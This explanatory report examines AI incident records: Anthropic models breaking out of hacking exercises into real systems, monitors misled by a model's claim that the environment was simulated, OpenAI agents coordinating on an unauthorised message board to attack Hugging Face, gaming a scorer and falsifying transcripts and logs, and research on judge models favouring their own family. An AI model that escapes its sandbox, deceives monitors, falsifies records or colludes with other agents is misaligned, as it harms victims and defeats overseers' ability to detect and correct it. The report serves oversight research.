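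The research model's decision to back off, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, turned out to be unusual. When the researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of cases. If successive decisions were independent, the model would back off within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If they are strongly correlated, a run that doesn't back off early may never do so. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

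Language models graded many of these results, and Anthropic could not check all the grades by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, where a grader's stable biases largely cancel out. The individual percentages are less reliable.

### Testing the monitor with and without the chain of thought

Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second-stage filter. Anthropic intends it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless actions like these. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the full pipeline.

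The company also tested the classifier from auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code that checks each proposed action and can block it.

| Recorded system | Offline monitor | Role of the model's own words | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would probably have missed the incident; flagged about 1% of actions | Without the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50% | 66% |
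| Opus 4.7 | Would have caught it; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | The model wrote openly that the target was real; no test without the chain of thought reported | 55% |
| Research model | Would have caught it | Detection probably depended on the model noticing the harm and writing about it | 7% |

The monitor, Opus 4.8, concluded from Mythos 5's chain of thought that the environment was simulated and the activity therefore permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged roughly fifty times as many actions. Opus 4.8 could therefore recognise the behaviour as suspicious, so a blind spot shared with Mythos 5 does not fully explain why it had flagged so few actions before.

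Hiding the research model's chain of thought from the monitor would have made the incident harder to detect. The monitor did not flag the model's instructions, tool calls or tool results, possibly because they did not make it clear that anybody had been harmed. It caught the incident because the model eventually wrote that it had attacked a real company. Opus 4.7's candour may have helped the monitor in the same way, but only a test without its chain of thought could confirm that. A company that always hid the reasoning from its monitors would prevent them from seeing some confessions as well as the excuses.

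Anthropic also did not publish the comparison needed to interpret the 50% figure. Capture-the-flag runs are full of hacking, so a monitor that cannot see the reasoning might flag half the actions in a harmless run too. For example, Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block users from misusing Claude for hacking, flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three transcripts, including many turns before the model had reached the internet. A monitor like that would catch every incident but would not distinguish incidents from ordinary exercises. Measuring how much the offline monitor improves without the chain of thought would require removing it from a set of harmless runs as well.

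The wording of the recorder's task may matter as much as what the recorder can read. When Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, it found the Mythos 5 incident, which the offline monitor would probably have missed. One plausible reason is that Claude may have been asked whether the model reached a real system, which is easier to judge than whether the model was reckless because the answer depends less on the model's excuse. Anthropic has not published Claude's instructions for the review or said whether it saw the chain of thought.

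Auto mode and the offline monitor failed on different transcripts. Auto mode would have blocked most of Mythos 5's actions but very few of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise and Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block such exercises. Together, auto mode and the monitor would have caught all three incidents. Two checks from the same developer can therefore catch what the other misses, at least when they do different jobs.

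### What three transcripts can show

The monitor test rests on one closely studied transcript per model. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, but Anthropic concentrated on the most aggressive one. A single case can prove that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, but not how often that happens. Even thousands of actions in one run add little evidence about frequency, because they share the same story, and a monitor that accepts the story once will probably accept it again.

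Anthropic had found all three transcripts by other means before testing the monitor, so they weren't a random sample, and the test could not include an incident that every method misses. Even in a random sample, one miss in three would be compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 6% to 79% (95% Wilson interval).

The results also can't be used to rank the three models by how well they mislead monitors. Each model had a different exercise and target, so the contrast could equally be due to the task or the model.

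Anthropic also did not report testing a monitor from another model family. The monitor and the recorded systems were all versions of Claude, so the test cannot show whether the monitor is lenient toward plausible excuses in general or toward Claude's in particular. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders could run the comparison with another developer's model. If that model also flagged 1% of actions with the chain of thought and 50% without it, the excuse would seem to be persuasive regardless of the monitor's model family. If it flagged 50% both times, the shared model family would become a more likely explanation for Claude's leniency, although the other model might simply be stricter with all agents. Transcripts from other developers' agents would help distinguish between those two explanations.

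Anthropic compared nine Claude models in a related test. It placed each model partway through the three transcripts, as if the earlier actions had been its own, and asked whether the systems were real. On the Mythos 5 and research-model transcripts, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were the least likely to acknowledge that the systems were real, doing so in about 0 to 22% of answers. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in about 65% and 79% of answers on those two transcripts. Opus 4.8 was also the model behind the monitor, and its poor result here may be related to the monitor's performance. But answering questions about actions in one's own conversation is a different task from reviewing another system's log, and Anthropic did not rerun the monitor with Mythos 5.1. The results do suggest that models in one family can differ considerably in how readily they accept the same account of events.

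### Anthropic's fixes

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In the retrospective test it reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, though Anthropic had built it with them in mind.

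Offline monitoring now covers nearly all internal use of agents. Anthropic plans to make the offline monitor more robust to biased reasoning, and in the meantime it runs an additional classifier instructed to look for incidents of this kind. It has also added the scenarios to its pre-release tests and promised to publish regularly what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it will report and when.

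Outside partners that test models with reduced safeguards now have to seal their test environments by default and check the seal before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the exercise is solvable, because agents tend to look elsewhere when a target is offline. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which can be false. Monitors should read the model's thinking, its actions and its network activity.

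Better detection will not help if reviewers dismiss correct warnings. In separate work on its training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes rejected its monitors' warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Reviewers could make the same mistake with incidents, and the company's statistics would then count a correct warning as a false alarm.

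### Questions about network logs

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wanted evidence from sources other than transcripts. In a letter of 2 September, he asked Anthropic whether it had collected network logs from the evaluation environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July. He had asked the company these questions in August and considered its reply insufficient.

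Network logs would be valuable because they do not depend on what a model writes. A connection to PyPI produces the same log entry whether the model calls PyPI real or simulated. Logs could also reveal gaps in the search's coverage, such as an evaluation environment that had contacted the internet but had none of its transcripts searched. A recorder would still need the transcripts to learn why a model acted as it did and whether it had permission.

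Anthropic conceded in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Its September report describes a search for addresses in transcripts but does not answer Casar's questions about the logs. It does address some of his other requests, including the one for the results of the resampling experiments. Casar had also asked which models, evaluation types and period the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, a week before the company disclosed a fourth.

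### METR's inquiry

Preparing the material for METR's inquiry exposed the missing transcripts, so the inquiry was useful before it produced any findings. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR is to investigate all four incidents, including the January one, which Anthropic has examined only briefly.

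METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December 2026, so the public explanation of them is still Anthropic's own. METR has published two other reviews, both about Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of that report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) drew on extensive non-public data, but it was about how much AI speeds up AI research.

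## The investigation of OpenAI's agents with the help of OpenAI's models

METR had already carried out an inquiry of this kind at OpenAI and published the results in August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the reading to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other instances of Sol had taken part in the attack.

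### What the agents did

In July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to exploit one particular flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

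Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answer, or flag, for any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra stressed that the agents went on coordinating after they had the answers. The same article puts the number of agents on the board in the thousands, more than the investigators counted.

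About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% ran on Sol, which is publicly available.

### Six days on site

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days, 30 and 31 July. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they asked for more. By the end of the visit they had about 285, along with a copy of the message board. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

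During their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how much of the activity the 285 transcripts covered. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI analyst look for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analyst could trace only three of them to the transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six, so the analyst had missed at least half of those that could be traced. OpenAI also repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. The transcripts therefore left out most of the activity. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as the names of services that the agents had used.

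For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI ran a text search for the board's name and supplied the 1,196 transcripts it returned, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated the test on a new sample of 100 messages. This time the analyst traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and identified a likely author for another six. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because the 95% Wilson interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%. Many transcripts have gaps or end early, so the investigators put the share of activity they could see at a bit over 90%.

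The investigators learned only during their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report written after the two days OpenAI first offered would not have mentioned the falsification.

### How the AI analysts worked

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the length of the transcripts to that of 10,000 novels, which would take one person 27 years to read at a novel a day. OpenAI gave the investigators free access to its models, and they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also switched off the filters against hacking content, which had interfered with the analysis at first.

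The main work went through four steps:

1. The investigators chose a behaviour to look for, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert them. They ran twelve searches of this kind over the full set of transcripts.
2. Sol read every transcript in chunks, each as long as the model could take in at once. It listed the entries that showed the behaviour, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The investigators had developed the rating criteria with AI assistance.
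3. Another Sol analyst read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts for context, and wrote up how common and how serious the behaviour was.
4. The investigators read what they could of these write-ups and spot-checked them against the transcripts.

A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the board's messages by project.

The investigators themselves read many of the board's messages and passages from many transcripts. An analyst had usually picked the passages, but some were random and OpenAI's researchers had pointed out others. The investigators spoke to nine of those researchers in some depth. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what some searches found, including the final search for agents evading security checks.

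This procedure is better at removing false alarms than at finding missed incidents. The analyst in the third step samples from the entries that Sol listed in the second, so it is unlikely to notice an entry that Sol left out. The investigators saw some of the rest in the random passages they read, but a few passages cannot reveal much about 10,000 novels' worth of text.

The investigators could measure the accuracy of the analysts' work where the right answer was known. For example, the transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the analysts built a method that estimated it from the moments when an agent saw a clock. The investigators tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and comparing each with the estimate. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, although the worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20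 actions, which matched the estimates to within a few minutes. The investigators had no known answers for checking whether an agent had meant to deceive anybody.

### Where the analysts went wrong

Wijk and colleagues report several ordinary errors. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it drew an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting people returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

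The first search for deception missed the falsified transcripts. The investigators found them in follow-up work and then designed a dedicated search, but it missed a case they already knew about, the falsification by the agent that had founded the message board.

Some of the numbers depended heavily on how Sol interpreted its instructions. In one search, it found that at least 20% of the agents had clearly expressed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria had put the share at around 50%.

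Better prompts helped somewhat, but the investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Albergotti reports that Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". The investigators also say that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

### Analysts that accepted the agents' point of view

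More worryingly, Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In the investigators' main example, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because the agent had approval from "the board" and, as far as it knew, might also have had the repository owner's approval.

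The board was the agents' own unauthorised message board. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job. The second opinion made the record worse, and anyone who counted the two analysts' mild verdicts as independent would have been misled.

There are at least two possible explanations. The analysts may have found the agents' reasoning persuasive, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5's claims about a simulation. They may also share an error with the agents. Many agents in the attack treated the message board as a legitimate authority, asking it for consent, waiting for vetoes and reporting security problems to it instead of to people. The second analyst made the same mistake when it counted the board's approval in the agent's favour. A comparison with analyst models from other developers could help distinguish these explanations, but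 Wijk and colleagues do not report one. They also do not say which model the agent in the example ran on, so we cannot tell from this case whether Sol judges Sol more leniently than it judges other OpenAI models.

Accepting the agents' perspective need not make a record milder. The agents wrote about teams, owners, deadlines and veto rules, and an analyst that took these terms at face value would make them look better organised than they were. The investigators worry that their anecdotes are too charitable about the agents' deceptions and also exaggerate how impressive the agents' cooperation was.

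The investigators also could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. Sol had cooperated in the attack while knowing that the activity was unwanted, and reading transcripts full of collusion might have made it more inclined to collude. They noticed no lies, but they are not confident that they would have. Their method would stop working if Sol deliberately left passages out, because a person can read a quoted passage and correct a description that is too kind, but will probably never see a passage that was omitted.

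### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain results that an agent had falsified, so the commands and results shown there do not match what the computer did. All the cases the investigators found were small, easily recognised tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were testing the technique for use against the scorer. The investigators found no sign that the agents were trying to fool human readers, although their evidence came from these same transcripts.

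A person who reads a falsified passage with perfect care will still record something that did not happen, and so will a model from any developer. Adding recorders does not solve this if they all read the same transcript. Suppose two recorders each misjudge 10% of honest transcripts, independently of each other, so that both are wrong on 1% of them. If 7% of all transcripts were false in a way that mattered and fooled both recorders, they would both be wrong about 8% of the time (0.93 × 0.01 + 0.07). The agents' actual falsifications were too small to have an effect like this, but the agents were developing the technique for larger uses.

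The figure of 96 is a minimum, since the search missed at least one known case and subtler ones would be harder to spot. Wijk and colleagues argue that the crude tests they found are far from a falsification that leaves no trace, and that they would have expected to see something in between if agents had got that far. That is reasonable, but they relied on Sol to look for those cases, and Sol had trouble following the technique.

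Agents also tried to edit or delete logs afterwards. The investigators found no successful attempt up to 13 July. They cannot say whether any succeeded in the following week, when agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, the end of that week.

Several kinds of evidence could expose a false result:

- The agent's chain of thought. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and some of them celebrated in it when a falsification worked. For Mythos 5, removing the chain of thought had made the monitor more alert. Here it would have removed some of the best evidence that the transcript was false.
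- Other agents' transcripts. A message that one agent posted also turns up in the transcripts of the agents that read it, so a single falsified transcript would conflict with the others.
- The victim's records. Hugging Face published its own account on 29 July, with code and evidence from its systems, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. KQED reports that the company had counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Its account and the transcripts agree that the agents lost access on 13 July.
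- Logs from OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators could request data from it but had no direct access.

The agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers and obtained administrator credentials for the OpenAI software repository that hosted their message board, so they might have been able to alter logs on those machines too. Copies the agents could not reach would be more trustworthy. Hugging Face's records also do not cover what the agents did inside OpenAI.

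### Which findings depend on the AI analysts

| Finding | Main basis | Check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Transcripts and messages | Hugging Face's own evidence |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Text search of OpenAI's transcripts | AI analysts traced 100 random messages |
| The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files | Counting rules, most of which AI analysts had written | The investigators looked at samples |
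| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sol's classification of transcripts | Spot checks |
| Most joined to learn about the scorer | Sol's reading of 100 agents' reasoning | No careful inspection, for lack of time |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Sol's searches | OpenAI's researchers had the same impression |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified results | Sol's search and follow-up analysis | The investigators describe examples |

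The break-in would be beyond doubt even if Sol had misread every transcript, but the agents' motives are much less certain. Sol found an interest in the scorer in 97 of 100 agents, and an interest in task solutions or other agents' runs in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%, though the investigators say the two were often hard to tell apart. Messages on the board give this judgement some independent support, because they show that agents already had a way to produce the flags.

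The direction in which leniency would bias a result also matters. Leniency would make Sol overlook attempts to deceive people, so the finding that these were rare is one of the weakest in the report. OpenAI's researchers agreed with this finding, and OpenAI's own monitoring had found nothing notable in the transcripts scanned so far, but neither is an outside check. A lenient analyst would readily report agents that wanted to warn somebody, yet Sol found at most six that had considered it and none that had tried, so leniency is unlikely to explain that result.

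### The dispute over the inquiry's independence

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure.

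Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is gone and the investigators have only days to read the records. Fortune also reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, which OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objected to the limits on the inquiry and cited nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had found since, which would be another coverage gap.

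The investigators also could not run the main model. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers cannot use it either. The investigators therefore could not do resampling experiments like those Anthropic ran on Mythos 5. As with Anthropic's first explanation, the account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face rests largely on what the agents wrote.

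OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators had quoted over 100 passages of raw chain of thought in their private report. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one, and the rest were paraphrased or left out. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their editing decisions.

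They still stand by their conclusions. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it, and that they took no payment beyond free use of its models. OpenAI told them it chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. It invited them back twice and gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

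The extra visits support both sides. On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader dataset, but OpenAI chose to proceed without it because assembling the data would take too long. OpenAI supplied most of what they needed less than two weeks later, after its own test confirmed that the first selection was badly incomplete. OpenAI did respond to evidence of a gap, but the investigators could not have forced it to.

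OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. According to Forlini, it omitted the prompt that OpenAI had given the agents and, unlike Hugging Face's account, contained no code. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims. Agreement between the two reports is weak confirmation of either, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work and the investigators depended on OpenAI's data.

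Common Dreams quotes two experts who want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. Such a body could set the scope of its own investigations and require a company to preserve the model. It would still have far too much text for people to read, but it could choose models from a different developer to analyze the text.

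## Whether models favour text from their own family

A model may favour text from its own family, which is one reason to give an agent's transcripts to another developer's model. Researchers have mostly tested this outside incident records, by having models judge summaries, exam answers and chatbot replies that they or other models wrote. Early experiments found strong favouritism, but later work attributes most of it to questions that were too hard for the judge.

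### The first experiments, on news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then read pairs of summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and chose the better one. The researchers measured self-preference as the model's average confidence in its own summary. To measure self-recognition, they used a separate prompt that asked the model which summary it had written. Models often choose an option because of its position, so the researchers asked every question twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the answers. Reversing the order changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

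All three models favoured their own summaries, apparently by more than quality justified. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs of summaries, with one in each pair written by each model. If they agreed about quality and had no bias, GPT-4's confidence in its own summaries and GPT-3.5's confidence in its own would add up to 100%. The actual totals were higher.

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles, which raised the models' self-recognition accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, fit the same line. The researchers also labelled summaries with the wrong authors. On one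 of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other set the labels made no clear difference. The researchers consider these results evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes preference.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks because their answers can be checked, whereas it is hard to say which of two summaries is better. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. If only one of the two answers is correct, we can tell whether a judge that picks its own answer is right to do so.

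Most of the preference was deserved. When the largest Qwen model picked its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was the correct one about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 965 of 1,000 pairs and wrong in the other 35. If it picks its own answer in 850 of the first group and 30 of the second, 97% of those picks are correct (850 out of 880), even though it picked its own answer in 86% of the pairs where that answer was wrong (30 out of 35).

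The 86% figure is more relevant to an incident record, because the record consists of cases where the recorded system did something wrong. A model that is an excellent judge on average could still record its own failures poorly. Chen and colleagues also found that the problem was worse in more capable models, at least in maths and general knowledge, and that it shrank when the judge reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

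### The correction for hard questions

The 86% has another possible explanation. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the correct solution, in which case it would often choose a wrong answer whoever had written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a baseline to separate this from real self-preference. For each question that the judge got wrong, they find another model that also got it wrong. The judge compares its own wrong answer with a correct one, and then compares the other model's wrong answer with the same correct one. The measure of self-preference is the difference:

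Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On subjective tasks, an answer counts as "wrong" if a panel of other models, or a single stronger model, preferred the competing answer. An invented example with three maths problems shows how the baseline works.

| Problem | Chance that the judge picks its own wrong answer | Chance that it picks another model's wrong answer | Difference |
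|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Average | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

The judge appears to have a self-preference of 60% without the baseline, but only 5 points remain with it, because the other 55 come from the difficulty of the problems. Roytburg and colleagues test whether the remaining difference could be due to chance with a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. Here the differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, so t = 5/(5/√3), or about 1.7. With only three problems, t would have to exceed 2.9 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 100 problems and the same average and spread, t would be 10, which would be very strong evidence of a bias, though the bias would still be only 5 points.

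Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 evaluation pairs from four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen. Hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, but 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. Both figures can be correct because a small bias can be significant in a large sample. When Llama 3.1 8B judged translations, its apparent self-preference fell from 42.4% to 3.1 points, which was still significant with 690 examples.

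Some judges kept a substantial bias. The largest Qwen model's figure for maths fell from 54.1% to 20.0 points, although this is based on only 20 problems. The starting figure is lower than Chen's 86% partly because Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts. The small Llama 3.2 3B went from 30.6% to −5.1 points, so it was slightly more likely to choose another model's mistake than its own. Two of the eleven judges had a significant bias in maths, compared with seven on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and larger models were again more prone to it.

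The most surprising result came from news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. This does not establish that they are biased against themselves. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better than the summaries they replaced, even if both were worse than the alternative. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that their matching is less secure on subjective tasks. The same difficulty would arise with incident summaries, because writing them is also subjective.

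The correction also affects the remedy. If a recorder overlooks an incident because the transcript is too hard for it, an equally weak model from another developer may well overlook it too, so a more capable model would be the better replacement. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, which had worked for Chen and colleagues, gave inconsistent results under the new baseline and seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

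### Preference for relatives

A recorder will often be a different model from the same family as the system it records. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No judge evaluated text it had written. Across 9,312 judgments, each family's answers did better with that family's judge than with the other judges, by 3.4 points (Llama) to 8.4 points (Gemma).

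Awuni and colleagues found that the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 percentage points. They measured this by comparing different judges' support for the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers would have misleadingly shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's the weakest, and every judge's ratings reflected this.

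Familiar wording may explain much of the effect. On average, judges gave each token (a word or part of one) about twice the probability in their own family's answers as in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%, though they caution that this is a correlation. The order of the answers was a bigger problem than family, since judges reversed 55% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

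Results from other studies differ on which families are biased. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) estimated the effect for Llama, Qwen and Sarvam at within 0.04 standard deviations of zero, after subtracting the human ratings of the same answers and the opinion of judges from outside the family. Qwen judges have thus been favourable, unfavourable and neutral towards Qwen in different studies, which suggests that the bias depends on the task and the model version and isn't a fixed trait of a family. To find out whether its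 recorder is biased, a company would have to test that recorder on the job it is used for.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, and they placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than the other models did. One of those two answers was the model's own, so the result may reflect a preference for its own answer more than for its relative's.

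*GAUGE* (2026) comes closer to incident records, because its judges rated conversations in which agents carried out tasks for simulated users. Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher ratings than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for other agents, on a seven-point scale. The study had only two judges, so it cannot show whether Opus was too lenient with Claude agents or GPT-5.5 was too harsh. The judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, which is enough for choosing the best agent, but an incident record often depends on a threshold. If a company escalated every case with a severity of 5 or more, a shift of 0.75 points could prevent some cases from being escalated.

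### Leniency towards every system

A judge model can also be too lenient towards all systems. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by AI institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly fraudulent, and others could lead the agent to leak private information. Two judge models and human annotators then read the full record of each agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answers, and decided whether it had behaved safely.

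The larger judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. Both judges tended to be more lenient than the humans, though in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter. In one case, the user asked for money to be moved from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. One judge identified that an agent had started a harmful task but recorded an "outright refusal".

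Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks, because the human annotators sometimes differed among themselves, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor. Seah and colleagues do not name the models, so readers cannot check whether any judge was from the same family as an agent. Still, the mistakes they describe are failures to notice or weigh what an agent did, and do not depend on who built it.

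General leniency can remove far more entries from a record than favouritism does, yet distort comparisons less. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents, and a recorder from the first developer leaves out 30 of each developer's incidents through general leniency, so it reports 70 for both. If it then excuses another seven of its own developer's incidents, the totals are 63 and 70. Favouritism caused just seven of the 67 omissions, but it is the only reason the recorder's own developer looks safer.

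### Which parts of a record a model has written

Most of these experiments measure a preference for text, so they apply only when the model compiling the record reads text written by its own family. A Claude model classifying a journalist's report about Claude has no familiar wording to favour, because the journalist wrote the text. The findings therefore mostly don't apply to public databases built on news stories, although *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites an estimate that 9% of online news articles are at least partly AI-generated.

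In a transcript, the agent writes the reasoning, messages and commands, while the computer produces the results. An incident summary written by the agent is entirely the agent's text. A recorder from the agent's family that has to choose between this summary and the victim's account is in much the same position as the judges in Chen's experiment. The same applies when one copy of a model reviews another copy's analysis, as happened in the investigation of OpenAI's agents.

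Nobody appears to have measured self-preference in that setting, but Roytburg's baseline could be adapted to it. Researchers would take transcripts for which people have established what happened. An agent from the recorder's family and an agent from another family would each write a misleading summary of every transcript, and the recorder would choose between each misleading summary and an accurate one. If it chose its own family's misleading summary in 40% of cases and the other family's in 35%, favouritism would account for 5 percentage points. The other 35 would reflect a general tendency to choose misleading summaries, which would be a more serious problem than the favouritism.

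Even a clear preference for a text would not prove leniency about the behaviour it describes. A recorder might choose a summary by a model from its own family because the summary is well organised, and still label the incident as sabotage. It could also rate a report's style poorly and play down the contents because they embarrass the recorder's developer.

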